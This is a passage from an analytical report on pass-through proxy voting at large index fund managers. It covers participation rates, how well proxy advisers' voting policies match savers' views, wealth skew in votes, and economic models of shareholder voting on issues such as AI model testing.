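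BlackRock's total index equity was $8.79 trillion, so clients who use the programme hold about a tenth of it. BlackRock does not split the $923 billion between institutions and individuals, but most of it is institutional. The programme served only institutions for its first years, more than 92% of institutional index equity is eligible, and Brav and colleagues attribute the high uptake to a mostly institutional client base. The $923 billion may also overstate how much new voting power the programme has given clients, because BlackRock counts separately managed accounts among the ways to take part, and their owners could already vote before the programme existed.

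State Street's programme covers $1.9 trillion, or 81% of its index equity. Brav and colleagues list eleven alternatives to State Street's own voting policy, open to institutions and some individuals. More than 60 institutional clients had joined by March 2025, according to figures that Gomtsian and Gosling cite. Calculating a rate comparable with the other two would require knowing how much money those clients have.

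In Britain, too, the choice mostly belongs to institutions. Legal & General's investment arm became the first UK manager to offer pass-through voting as a standard service, in 2023. Gomtsian and Gosling found every main design in use there, from menus to voting on single items. Their 46 interviewees gave two main reasons why asset owners want it. A pension fund that uses several managers may find them voting its shares in opposite directions, and it wants one consistent vote. Other asset owners cannot find a manager that both shares their views and suits them as an investment. Many of the UK and European managers interviewed disliked the practice but would offer it if clients demanded it.

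Those interviews explain institutions' motives well, but the interviewees were senior professionals, so we learn little about what British pension savers want or whether anyone has asked them. Vanguard has launched a UK pilot with four funds, open only to professional investors (Vanguard, 2026).

Vanguard is therefore the best test of whether individuals will answer. Participants rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. But Vanguard opened the programme to many more funds in the same period, and eligible assets grew about fifteenfold, so the share of eligible assets held by participants rose only from a little over 3% to a little under 4%.

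Counting people gives much the same result. In July 2025, 82,000 of about 4 million eligible shareholders, or 2%, had chosen a policy. Vanguard's latest count, from around the start of 2026, was nearly 22 million eligible investors. If that number hasn't changed much since, 507,000 participants would be slightly more than 2%.

The number of investors who take part will probably keep rising. Vanguard plans to include all its US equity index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for $120 billion in funds that have yet to join. Across the industry, more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier, according to Broadridge data reported by Almazora. But the Vanguard figures give little reason to expect that a larger fraction of the investors offered a choice will use it.

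### Checking the count against the votes

Brav and colleagues estimated participation from the votes of eight Vanguard funds in the 2025 season. The funds had to report how many shares they voted under each policy. Vanguard's own policy governed 98.16% of the money, the board-aligned policy 0.70%, the Egan-Jones policy 0.60%, the Glass Lewis policy 0.53% and mirror voting 0.01%.

It would be wrong to conclude that 1.84% of the money took part, because some savers actively choose Vanguard's own policy. Among participants, that policy accounted for 35% of the money. If *p* is the participation rate, the money under Vanguard's policy consists of 35% of *p* plus everyone who did not take part:

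p × 0.35 + (1 − p) = 0.9816

This simplifies to 0.65*p* = 0.0184, so *p* is about 2.8%. As a rough check, the board-aligned policy had 24% of participants' money and 0.70% of the total, which gives 0.0070 / 0.24, or about 2.9%.

Vanguard's figures for the same funds imply participation of about 3.4%. Part of the gap is probably due to late choices, since Vanguard counted everyone who had picked a policy by the end of July, including some who had missed the record dates. Participation also varied by fund, from 1.1% in a fund that tracks the 1,000 largest US companies to 5.1% in one designed to reduce investors' tax. It was 4.9% in the ESG fund, whose investors had already shown an interest in how companies behave.

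The 1.84% is a better measure of savers' influence over a company than the 2.8%, because it is the share of the vote they took away from Vanguard's policy. If a manager held 8% of a company and its savers behaved like this, they would redirect about 0.15% of the company's votes. Figures for 2026 are a little higher. Investors with nearly 4% of the eligible money took part, and 72% of that money went to policies other than the fund's own, so savers redirected about 2.7% of the eligible votes. On an 8% stake, that is still only about 0.2% of the company's votes. The largest group of savers who left the fund's policy, with 38% of participating money, chose to follow company boards, which Vanguard's own policy also does in most votes.

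### Why most savers do not answer

In surveys, most savers express interest in having a say in how their funds vote. Vanguard's *Investors report strong interest in proxy voting choice* (2025) reports that 66% of the more than 1,000 investors surveyed said they would take part in a voting choice programme offered through their retirement plan. In a 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, also for Vanguard, 85% thought it important for managers to consider their preferences when voting, and 55% expressed strong interest in these programmes.

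The 66% and the 2.8% describe different groups of people. The survey question was about retirement plans, where many savers have never had the choice because their employer hasn't offered it. But a gap this large is hard to explain by access alone. Saying "yes" to a pollster takes little effort, and Vanguard, which commissioned both surveys, wants its own programme to grow. The answers are better evidence that savers like the idea than that they will act on it.

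Inconvenience partly explains why so few savers take part. Brav and colleagues report that in the earlier pilot nearly 5% of invited investors with accounts at Vanguard took part, compared with 1.7% of those who held the funds elsewhere and had to follow a postcard or an email to another company's site. Measured by the value of holdings, the gap in 2025 was wider, at 9% against about 1.5%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the extra steps, because people who open an account directly with Vanguard may already be more interested in their investments. Even when investors could choose a policy with a few clicks in an account they already used, those with about nine-tenths of the money left the default in place.

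Economists call the deeper reason rational apathy. It makes sense for a voter with a tiny stake not to study a question, because they would gain almost nothing from doing so. A saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund has $429 in Microsoft. If a proposal would raise Microsoft's value by 1%, an enormous effect for a shareholder proposal, the saver would gain $4.29 if it passed. But the chance that the saver's thirteen fund shares decide the result is practically zero, so the expected gain doesn't justify spending half an hour comparing voting policies. Brav and colleagues add that fund investors have even less reason to pay attention than people who own shares directly, because a fund spreads their money over hundreds of companies.

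The theory fits the difference between BlackRock and Vanguard. A pension fund with billions of dollars has more at stake in each vote, employs people to think about it, and may have to explain its votes to its members. The theory doesn't explain as well why 507,000 people did choose, since the financial case against bothering applies to them too. Presumably many of them wanted to express a view, much as people vote in national elections without expecting to decide the outcome. Savers who worry about AI might choose for the same reason, but they couldn't tell from Vanguard's invitation that it has anything to do with AI.

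It is also unclear why savers keep the default. They may trust the manager, may not care, or may never have opened the email. The manager casts the same vote in each case, so the 96% of Vanguard's eligible money that stays with the default does not show that savers endorse how Vanguard votes on AI.

### What the rules allow

The SEC's December 2026 guidance, release IA-7041, lets the manager and the fund's board choose the design. Besides mirroring, passing votes through or not voting at all, they can agree that the manager will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement and get informed consent, which the board can give without asking the savers.

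The SEC directs the guidance particularly at index funds and other funds that invest by formula. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule". One objection to index funds not voting is that meetings might lack a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be present to make decisions. The SEC cites a September 2026 working paper by the law professors Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, who estimate that only about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum without index funds. Abstentions count towards the quorum, so funds can prevent even these shortfalls without taking a side.

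If a fund stops voting and offers no pass-through option, nobody expresses its savers' views, and the votes of the company's other shareholders count for more. A fund could instead pass votes through to savers who choose a policy and leave the rest unvoted, much as the INDEX Act would have required. Those savers would then determine all of the votes the fund casts, though these would still cover only a few per cent of its shares.

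Gomtsian and Gosling cite a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that White House officials were considering a more drastic rule, which would make index managers vote in line with the fund investors who choose to vote. The word "mirror" is misleading here, because the fund would copy its own participating savers instead of the company's other shareholders. At Vanguard's 2026 level of participation, investors with about 4% of the eligible money would decide how the funds voted the other 96%. That would give savers' choices real influence at companies like Microsoft and Amazon, but it would also let a small group of volunteers speak for everyone who did not reply. The December guidance does not include this requirement.

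Companies can also collect voting instructions themselves. In September 2025 the SEC's staff raised no objection to ExxonMobil's plan to let individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting. Shareholders can exclude contested board elections and mergers, override the instruction for a particular meeting, or cancel it. Following the board is the only standing instruction offered, whereas Vanguard's menu has that option and four others.

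Standing instructions make voting easier for people who rarely vote, so they could raise turnout a great deal, with all the added votes going to the board's side. Suppose that, at a company with such a programme, an AI safety proposal the board opposes would have won by 52 votes to 48. If standing instructions add 10 votes for the board, the proposal gets 52 of 110 votes, or 47%, and fails. Savers in an index fund cannot join such a programme because the fund owns the shares.

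## Whether the voting policies on offer match savers' views

Savers in pass-through voting usually pick a policy by its name and a sentence or two of description. The votes then follow the rules of whoever wrote the policy, often a proxy adviser. In the best test so far, the closest of 14 policies agreed with the average American on about three-quarters of corporate questions. Few savers can choose from that many policies. Three of Vanguard's five options vote almost identically on social proposals, which would probably include most requests about AI.

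### How closely the best policy fits

*How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Public and Investor Preferences?* (Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan, 2024) reports a survey of 3,485 US adults in December 2023. Respondents imagined that they were shareholders in a fictional conglomerate and said whether they supported, opposed or were not sure about proposals such as disclosing its lobbying, ending firearm sales by 2030 or appointing an independent chair. The survey had 46 questions (25 on social issues, 13 on governance and eight on the environment), none of them about AI, and each person answered 37. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by gender, race, age and education.

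They then read the guidelines, averaging 57 pages each, for 14 voting policies from ISS and Glass Lewis, and worked out what vote each policy would lead to on the same questions. The agreement score is the percentage of questions on which a person and a policy match, leaving out "not sure" answers. Someone with a view on 30 questions who matches a policy on 24 of them has a score of 80%.

Glass Lewis's ESG policy matched the average respondent on 71.5% of questions, and its corporate governance policy on only 28%. The Big Three's default policies had some of the lowest match rates. If every respondent had the policy that suited them best, the average match rate would be 76.7%. That average was about the same for people who own stocks, and slightly higher for Democrats (77.5%) than for Republicans (74.3%).

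Montagnes and colleagues call 76.7% relatively low, given that a random policy would score 50%. Even that comparison overstates the menu's performance, because they picked the best of 14 policies for each person. If 14 policies had answered 37 questions at random, the best of them would match a person on about 64% of the questions. Real policies resemble each other, so chance raises the best score by less than that, but the menu's advantage over chance is still smaller than the apparent 27 points. In a 2025 summary, Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan accept that some readers will find the score high and others low, and suggest asking whether a menu of similar length could do better.

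An individual saver would probably get a worse match. BlackRock offered the 14 policies to institutions, and Vanguard offers only one of them, Glass Lewis ESG. Finding the best of the 14 would also require reading about 800 pages of guidelines.

On the other hand, the method may understate how well the policies fit savers' views, because the researchers counted a policy as opposed to a proposal if it did not mention the issue. For example, Glass Lewis's Catholic policy takes no position on disclosing lobbying, so it was counted as opposed to a measure that most respondents liked. In practice, the adviser would have to judge how to vote.

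### Placing people and policies on one scale

A low score could mean that people's opinions are too random for any policy to fit, or that their opinions are consistent but no policy is close to them. To tell these apart, Montagnes and colleagues used a method that political scientists developed for studying votes in legislatures. It gives each person a position, *x*, on a scale. Each proposal has two positions: *a* for the company if the proposal passes, and *b* if it fails. A person supports the proposal if this quantity is above zero:

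(x − b)² − (x − a)² + random error

People usually prefer whichever outcome is closer to their own position. Suppose *a* is −1 and *b* is 1. For someone at −2, the first two terms give 9 − 1 = 8, so they will probably support the proposal. For someone at 0.5, they give 0.25 − 2.25 = −2, so they will probably oppose it. The method finds the set of positions that best explains all the answers together. The researchers placed the voting policies on the same scale as the people by treating each policy as another respondent.

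The analysis used three scales. The first runs broadly from left to right and covers issues such as emissions, firearms and pay gaps. The second covers socially conservative restrictions, such as ending sales of contraception or pornographic magazines. The third mainly covers lobbying, campaign donations and board diversity. Together they predicted more than 80% of answers correctly on 35 of the 46 questions, so people's opinions are far from random.

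The policies, however, are clustered in a small part of this space. Many respondents, often Democrats, are well to the left of all of them, and many Republicans are far from any policy on the third scale. The Big Three's own policies are close to the ISS policy that generally follows company boards on environmental and social questions.

### What would improve the match

Montagnes and colleagues tested adding a policy that supports whatever most respondents support. On its own, this policy scored 78.1%, slightly above the 76.7% average that people would get if each chose the best of the 14 existing policies. Adding it to the menu raised that average to 83.7%. The average also rose when the new policy replaced an existing one, so the gain did not depend on a longer menu.

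The result is weaker when people with more stock count for more, as they do in a real vote. The majority policy alone then scores 74.3%, below the existing menu's 77%, although adding it to the menu still raises the best score to 82.7%. The majority policy also has an unfair advantage in both tests, because it includes a position on every question and the researchers counted a missing position in any other policy as opposition.

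Brav and colleagues suggest letting savers choose an outside policy for environmental and social proposals only, which made up less than 2% of votes in 2024, and leave the rest to the manager. This would suit a saver who has views about AI but not about auditors. The saver would have less to read, and the manager would keep most of its votes and still have reason to study companies.

Survey respondents did not have to consider trade-offs, according to the Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?*, an account of a talk Montagnes gave in December 2025. This weakness affects all these scores, since it is easy to support paid sick leave at a hypothetical company. Glass Lewis ESG was the best match for more respondents than any other policy, but it attracted only 18% of the participating money at Vanguard in 2025, less than the board-aligned or the Egan-Jones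 policy. Part of the gap may come from counting money instead of people, and savers who opt in may not be typical. Some people may also favour a policy's positions in a survey but reject it when their own savings are involved.

### What the policies did in 2024–25

Brav and colleagues compared Vanguard's own votes from July 2024 to June 2025 with those under three other options on its menu. The table shows how often the votes under each option differed from Vanguard's.

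| Type of vote | Votes | Board-aligned | Egan-Jones | Glass Lewis ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 12,769 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 28.3% |
| Director elections | 9,134 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Advisory votes on executive pay | 1,181 | 1.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Approval of the auditor | 1,245 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Shareholder proposals: governance | 157 | 19.1% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| Shareholder proposals: environmental | 49 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
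| Shareholder proposals: social | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 48.0% |

A saver who switches from Vanguard's policy to the board-aligned one therefore changes about one vote in 90. Of the three policies, only Glass Lewis ESG often differs from Vanguard's. These rates imply that it differed in about 3,600 votes, of which about 2,200 were director elections and only about 80 were on environmental or social proposals.

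The votes on auditors are the strangest. Vanguard supported every company's auditor, and so did Glass Lewis's standard "benchmark" policy wherever Brav and colleagues could compare the two. The ESG policy opposed more than four in ten, because a rule deep in its guidelines is to vote against any auditor that a company has clearly kept for 20 years or more. It opposed 74% of auditors in Vanguard's fund of the very largest companies and 34% in a small-company fund, which suggests that large companies change auditors less often. Brav and colleagues think the rule is meant to appeal to European clients, because long auditor tenures are less accepted in Europe. A saver who chose the ESG policy out of concern for the climate is unlikely to have expected these votes.

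The director votes are harder to explain. Brav and colleagues found 1,014 elections in which the ESG policy and Glass Lewis's own benchmark disagreed. In 664 of these, they matched the ESG vote to a written rule, such as those on directors who have served too long, boards that are less than a third female, or companies without a net-zero emissions target. They found no stated reason for the other 350. Glass Lewis may have had good grounds for those votes, but a saver could not have predicted them even after reading the guidelines.

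The Egan-Jones policy differed from Vanguard on a quarter of pay votes and half of governance proposals, although its "wealth-focused" label gives it a reputation for supporting management. Egan-Jones judges pay with a private model. Brav and colleagues checked the model's results by estimating what each chief executive would normally earn, given the company's size, performance and industry. Egan-Jones was 11 percentage points more likely to oppose pay at companies where it exceeded that estimate by more than the median. On governance, the policy commits Egan-Jones to supporting certain proposals that give shareholders more power, whatever the company says in reply.

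Voting policies with similar names can lead to different votes. Montagnes and colleagues found that Glass Lewis's climate policy supported disclosing gender pay gaps, while the ISS climate policy did not.

### What a saver who cares about AI finds

None of the policy names that Brav and colleagues list for the Big Three mentions AI. The names refer to topics such as climate, Catholic values, public pensions and Taft-Hartley plans, which are pension plans linked to trade unions. To find any rule about AI, savers have to read a policy's guidelines, which advisers typically review every year.

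Where a policy has no specific rule, its general approach to social proposals is the best guide to how it would vote. Suppose a shareholder asks Microsoft to report on outside testing of its models, and the board recommends voting against, as boards nearly always do on social and environmental proposals. The board-aligned policy would oppose the proposal. Egan-Jones would probably oppose it too, because it rejects social proposals unless they directly add value at the company. Vanguard makes its own judgment, but it sided with the board on 99 of the 100 social proposals in the table. The mirror option would follow other shareholders. Only Glass Lewis ESG offers a realistic chance of a vote in favour, since it opposed the board on at least 47 of those 100 proposals. The 100 cover every social topic, so the policy's record on AI alone could differ.

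Choosing the ESG policy also commits the saver to its other rules. A conservative who wants AI developers to be more careful but dislikes diversity rules and net-zero targets has no suitable option at Vanguard. Microsoft also cannot tell whether a vote under the ESG policy came from someone worried about AI. The policy might oppose a Microsoft director for serving too long, which is unrelated to a saver's concern about model testing.

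Savers who mainly want to weaken founder control have a wider choice of policies. Proposals to give every share one vote are governance proposals, on which Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis ESG both often vote differently from Vanguard. These savers would need to check that equal voting rights are among the measures Egan-Jones promises to support.

### Whether the manager's votes already fit

A poor range of voting policies would matter less if people already held funds that voted as they would. Zytnick (2022), in *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?*, tested whether they do, using Broadridge records for 2015 to 2017. Some fund investors also own shares directly, so he could compare how they voted those shares with how their funds voted. He focused on social and environmental proposals, where disagreements are more likely to be about values than about knowledge of a company.

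Overall, individuals and funds supported these proposals at similar rates. But people's views had almost no relation to which funds they held. Some funds supported almost none of the proposals and others as many as 70%, while the average investor in nearly all of them supported about 30%. Similar funds that voted in opposite ways had investors with the same opinions on average. ESG funds were the exception, because both they and their investors were more favourable to the proposals. Zytnick reports the same pattern in a 2024 revision and attributes it partly to limited attention, because people notice a fund's obvious features, such as an ESG label, but not its voting record.

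Most fund investors cast no votes of their own, and those who do may not be typical. Zytnick checked for this by using the paper ballots that some companies mail out, which raise turnout without changing how people vote. Adjusting for who votes barely changed individuals' overall support for management, which stayed between 86% and 88%. But the data are from before AI became a common subject of shareholder proposals, and people who own shares directly may differ from those who only have a pension.

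Barry, Pinnington and Zhao (2025), in *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting*, warn against reading preferences directly from votes. A large shareholder's vote changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split. If small shareholders support a management proposal only when they have good evidence for it, a proposal that half of them support is probably good, and a large shareholder can reasonably vote for it despite some doubts. It will then support management more often than small shareholders do, even if it wants the same things. The effect weakens when everyone relies on the same proxy adviser, because the others' votes then add little new information.

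Barry and colleagues used votes on pay to estimate the size of the effect. The Big Three supported 90% to 95% of management's proposals, compared with 82% for small shareholders. After the correction, the underlying preferences of BlackRock and Vanguard were indistinguishable from those of small shareholders, and State Street's were only slightly more favourable to management. So when Egan-Jones and Vanguard disagree about a pay package, they may want the same thing but have different information.

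This correction depends on shareholders voting as if they could decide the result. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, doubt that many do, because the margin is under five percentage points in only 2.7% of corporate elections. The correction also matters less for AI proposals that depend on values. But it is still a reason not to treat every difference between a saver's vote and a manager's as a failure of representation.

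### How proxy advisers choose a slant

Câmara and colleagues offer an explanation of why voting advice may not match what most investors want, even when advisers are honest and have no political aims. In their model, each proposal has a social return, *s*, and a financial return, *r*. A fund that puts weight *θ* on social returns values the proposal at:

θs + (1 − θ)r

An adviser chooses a weight of its own, its slant, and recommends a vote in favour when the proposal's value at that weight is above zero. Funds also differ in how much they care about their voting record, which the model calls *λ*. A fund that advertises its votes to attract clients has a high *λ* and will pay more for advice that suits it. A single adviser that can charge each fund what the advice is worth earns most by choosing the average of its customers' weights, counting each in proportion to *λ*:

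slant = sum of (λ × θ) / sum of λ

Suppose an adviser has three customers. Two are ordinary funds with *θ* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1, and the third is a socially responsible fund with *θ* = 0.8 and *λ* = 4. The adviser's slant is (0.1 + 0.1 + 3.2) / 6, or about 0.57. A proposal has a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1. If the ordinary funds knew the facts, they would value it at 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and reject it. At the adviser's slant it is worth about 0.7, so the adviser recommends it. All three funds follow the advice because it is better than no information, so the proposal passes unanimously.

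The model describes funds buying advice, so it only partly applies to savers choosing from a menu, but the same commercial logic seems to explain what the menus offer. Glass Lewis wrote its Taft-Hartley policy for pension trustees who follow the guidelines of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, and its Catholic policy for religious investors. Managers later offered such policies to savers. A policy designed around AI will probably appear when enough institutions are willing to pay for one, regardless of how many savers want it.

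Advisers also do not earn more by serving savers better. Brav and colleagues report that managers typically pay advisers a fixed fee, regardless of how many savers choose a policy or how well it fits them, and that savers rarely switch. Brav and colleagues suggest tying the fee to the amount of money invested by savers who choose the policy. This would reward advisers for attracting savers, but an appealing name might attract as many savers as better rules would.

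Competition has increased since Montagnes and colleagues' survey. ISS and Glass Lewis had 91% of the mutual fund business in 2021, but the three largest managers now all offer a policy from Egan-Jones, and State Street also offers one from Bowyer Research for US government bodies. Câmara and colleagues predict this kind of specialisation, with each firm serving one type of investor, and show that it can make results less representative if investors in the middle get advice that suits them less well than before. The problem would disappear if there were an adviser for every type of investor, but the market is far from that.

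Savers get little help from regulation. Brav and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that proxy advisers are lightly regulated and have few duties to disclose their clients, finances or votes. Of the three main firms, only ISS files the SEC's disclosure form for investment advisers. In 2025 a US court ruled that voting advice is not "solicitation", the legal category that would have brought it under the SEC's proxy rules, and Texas passed its own law on proxy advisers. Brav and colleagues want the SEC to require regular disclosure of the votes cast under each policy. For now, savers depend on managers to publish those votes.

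### When a coarse policy is still worth choosing

A policy can fit a saver's views imperfectly and still be better than the default. If the saver cares equally about every vote, the policy is an improvement when they agree with it on more than half of the votes where it differs from the manager's. For example, on the 48 social proposals where Glass Lewis ESG and Vanguard disagreed, a saver who would side with the ESG policy on most of them gains by switching, while one who would side with it on only ten is better off with Vanguard.

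Savers with strong views are therefore the most likely to benefit, and Zytnick's data suggest that many individuals hold such views. The voter's identity explained 65% of the variation in individuals' votes on social and environmental proposals, while the particular proposal explained only 3%. A fixed policy suits people who vote that consistently. It may work less well for proposals about AI, because a saver could want outside testing of the most powerful models and still oppose a ban on selling them.

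Before choosing, a saver or trustee can check several things:

- Search the current guidelines for "artificial intelligence", then find the rule for shareholder proposals on subjects the guidelines don't mention. "Case by case" means that the adviser decides.
- Look up past votes on AI proposals at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Vanguard's voting website shows how each policy on its menu voted. The proposals on which a policy and the default differed are the ones to study.
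- Read the rules on directors, pay and auditors, which govern most of the votes. A saver who objects to them has to decide whether a few votes on AI are worth it.
- A trustee can ask whether the manager will apply a custom rule on AI and leave everything else to its own policy. If not, the trustee can ask the adviser to explain in writing any vote that its guidelines do not cover.
- Repeat the search each year, because the adviser can change the rules while the policy keeps its name.

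## Whose views are counted, and what is lost when savers vote

Even if every saver chose a policy that perfectly matched their views, the votes would still mostly express the views of wealthy people, because people with more money invested have more votes. Economists have also built models in which savers' votes lead to less informed or more extreme decisions than a manager's would. These problems are small while savers redirect less than 3% of eligible votes, as at Vanguard, but they would grow if the programmes attracted more savers.

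### Nine savers against one

Suppose ten savers own a $1 million fund that divides its votes according to how much each has invested. One has $910,000 in it and the other nine have $10,000 each. A proposal asks an AI developer to pay for outside testing before each release. If the nine support it and the one opposes it, the fund casts 9% of its votes in favour and 91% against. Every saver's view is counted, but the fund votes overwhelmingly against a proposal that nine of its ten savers support.

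Real ownership is also very unequal. In early 2026 the less wealthy half of US households held 1.1% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. If votes followed these holdings, a household in that half would have, on average, about one forty-fifth as many votes as the average US household. The wealthiest 1% held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and its series for the next 9%. On average, a household in the top 1% would therefore have about twelve times as many votes as one in the next 9%.

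These figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which count shares in private corporations, which index funds don't hold, together with listed ones. They therefore probably exaggerate how unequal voting in index funds would be. They also leave out individual workplace retirement accounts, such as 401(k) plans. The wealthiest 1% own only about 12% of the money in those accounts (the sum of the Federal Reserve's figures for the top 0.1% and the next 0.9%), so passing votes through to pension savers would spread votes more evenly than passing them through to people with investment accounts. However, employers can choose a voting policy for pension savers.

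Many people have no votes because they own no shares. Pew Research Center reports that 66% of White families in the United States owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and pensions, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families. Among families with shares, the median holding was $67,800 for White families, $16,500 for Black families and $24,500 for Hispanic families. Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest in the country, while the youngest families became poorer over the previous three years, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Young people will live with AI the longest but have the least money with which to vote on it. These figures cover only the United States, although people almost everywhere use American AI models or compete with them for work.

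Weighting votes by money distorts the result only if richer and poorer savers want different things. The survey by Montagnes and colleagues suggests a modest difference on corporate questions in general, because a policy that sided with most respondents matched respondents' views slightly less well when those with more stock were given more weight. The survey had no questions about AI, where the difference could be larger or smaller.

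### When shareholders can make up for weak regulation

Even an unrepresentative group of owners might do some good if governments are failing to regulate. Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2024) examine this possibility in *Voting on Public Goods*, using a model in which the same people vote twice. They first vote as citizens, with one vote each, for a politician who sets a subsidy for something that companies can do for the public. They then vote as shareholders, with one vote per share, on how much of it each company does. The paper's main example is climate investment, but outside testing of AI models also fits, since the developer pays and everyone benefits.

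The subsidy is imperfect because regulators cannot always tell useful spending from spending that only looks useful. The model measures this flaw with *δ*, which is zero when policy works perfectly. Let *c* be how strongly the median citizen wants testing, and *s* how strongly the median shareholder wants it, counting by shares. With costs set to a convenient scale, the amount of testing is:

- c / (1 + δ) if companies only maximise profit
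- (c + δs) / (1 + δ) if companies follow shareholders' votes

When *δ* is zero, both formulas give *c*, so shareholder voting makes no difference. If shareholders push companies to test more, citizens vote for a smaller subsidy, which returns the total to what the median citizen wanted. This complete cancellation also requires that the subsidy and the taxes that fund it do not shift money between groups.

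Now suppose policy is flawed, with *δ* = 0.5, *c* = 6 and *s* = 3. Companies that only maximise profit do 6 / 1.5 = 4 units of testing. Companies that follow their shareholders do (6 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 5 units, which is closer to what citizens want, even though shareholders care only half as much about testing as citizens do. Wasteful spending also falls from 2 units to 1, because the government needs a smaller subsidy.

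Shareholders can also make a citizen worse off. In the model, this happens when the median shareholder wants the public good more than twice as strongly as the citizen does, which here means *s* above 12. Well before that point, once *s* passes *c*, citizens replace the subsidy with a tax, and companies waste money on appearing less public-spirited than they are. Döttling and colleagues see a real counterpart in the campaign against ESG investing, in which politicians introduced bills in 37 US states and 22 states passed some form of law.

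A negative *s* also hurts citizens, because the median shareholder then wants less testing than a company would do for profit alone. A wealthy owner could want less testing if their other businesses would gain from getting new models sooner.

The size of a person's stake also affects how willing they are to vote for spending the company's money. A saver who owns one billionth of a developer loses only $1 when it spends $1 billion on testing. A large owner loses more and has more reason to hold back, which partly offsets the influence of wealthy people who want companies to spend heavily on such things. Dual-class shares weaken this restraint because they give founders votes without a matching share of the cost.

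Döttling and colleagues also show that pass-through voting can reduce small savers' influence. In their example, 40 small investors each own 1% of a company and care little about the public good. Three wealthy investors own 25%, 20% and 15% and care a lot about it. If everyone votes directly, the wealthy three decide the result with 60% of the votes. If the 40 small investors and the one with 15% instead invest through a fund, its manager votes their combined 55% in line with their average interest. The fund then decides the result, and small investors own 40 of its 55 percentage points. Passing the votes through would split the fund's block and return the decision to the wealthy three. The example depends on the manager putting clients' interests ahead of personal opinions, and on the fund being large enough to decide the vote.

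AI regulation is far from the model's perfect case. A regulator that requires testing cannot easily distinguish a thorough test from one designed to find nothing, which is the flaw that *δ* measures. Shareholders therefore have room to help. But the basic model assumes that shareholders can get companies to do the useful kind of testing, and savers are unlikely to be better judges of that than regulators. In an extension, shareholders see value in wasteful spending, as when a company misleads them about its environmental record. Their pressure then adds to the waste, and citizens cut the subsidy further, which reduces useful spending too. The model also has a single electorate, whereas in practice a person in Kenya or Brazil who objects to American shareholders' decisions cannot vote for a different American policy in response.

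### What a crowd of savers knows

A manager's staff usually know more about a company than a saver does, but a large group of people who each know a little can be right more often than one expert. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a manager and a group of savers each judge whether a proposal would make a company safer. The manager is right 90% of the time and each saver 60% of the time, and the savers judge independently and decide by majority.

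| Number of savers | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 41 | about 90% |
| 101 | about 98% |

The figure for nine savers is the chance that at least five are right:

sum over k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k) = 0.73

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* savers out of nine. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so about 40 savers match the manager and 101 clearly outperform it. With millions of savers, an index fund's vote would almost never be wrong.

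This result depends on savers studying the question. If they all guess, the majority is right half the time, however many vote. If ten of the 101 study the proposal and the other 91 guess, the majority is right about 58% of the time. And if a misleading campaign reduces each saver's accuracy to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, because a large group magnifies any shared tendency, including a tendency to be wrong.

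The savers' mistakes also have to be independent. If all 101 rely on the same news story, their votes amount to one judgment, which is right 60% of the time. If that happens on half of all proposals, and they judge independently on the other half, the majority is right (60 + 98) / 2, or 79%, of the time, which is worse than the manager.

Pass-through voting is much closer to this second failure than to the ideal crowd. If a thousand savers choose Glass Lewis's ESG policy, their votes on an AI proposal all repeat Glass Lewis's judgment, and the savers chose the policy before they could know what the proposal would be. The manager's 90% may also be too high. Stewardship teams cannot study every vote closely, and nobody has shown that any of them is good at predicting which requests would make an AI developer safer.

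### When a saver should leave the vote to the manager

Malenko and Malenko (2023), in *Voting Choice*, study what happens when savers can decide for themselves whether to vote or to leave the vote to the manager. Their model works as follows:

1. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for everyone. If it passes, each saver gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. If it fails, nothing changes.
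2. Each saver also has a personal view of the proposal, *x*, which may be ethical or political. A positive *x* adds to the value of passing it and a negative *x* subtracts from it.
3. The manager judges whether the proposal is good with accuracy *p*. In the main version, savers know nothing about this and know only their own *x*.

Take a saver with a positive *x*. Their choice matters only if the other votes are tied. If they vote, they support the proposal and it passes. The possible gain and loss from step 1 cancel out on average, so they expect to gain *x*. If they delegate, the manager supports the proposal half the time, and when it does, the proposal is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, plus *x*. Delegating is therefore worth half of (2p − 1 + x), which is more than *x* whenever *x* is below 2p − 1. The same reasoning applies to negative views, so a saver should delegate when:

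|x| < 2p − 1

If a manager is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.8, so savers should vote only if their personal view matters to them almost as much as the factual question. If the manager is right 55% of the time, the threshold is 0.1, and almost any conviction is enough reason to vote. A saver who doubts that a manager understands AI therefore has good reason to keep the vote, even if the saver understands AI no better.

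If savers all want the same thing and information costs nothing, letting them choose between voting and delegating to the manager is at least as good as making everyone vote or having the manager cast every vote. Savers with useful knowledge, such as a pension fund that knows a local company well, vote for themselves, and the others delegate. Compulsory voting would lose this advantage by making savers vote even when they know they have nothing to add.

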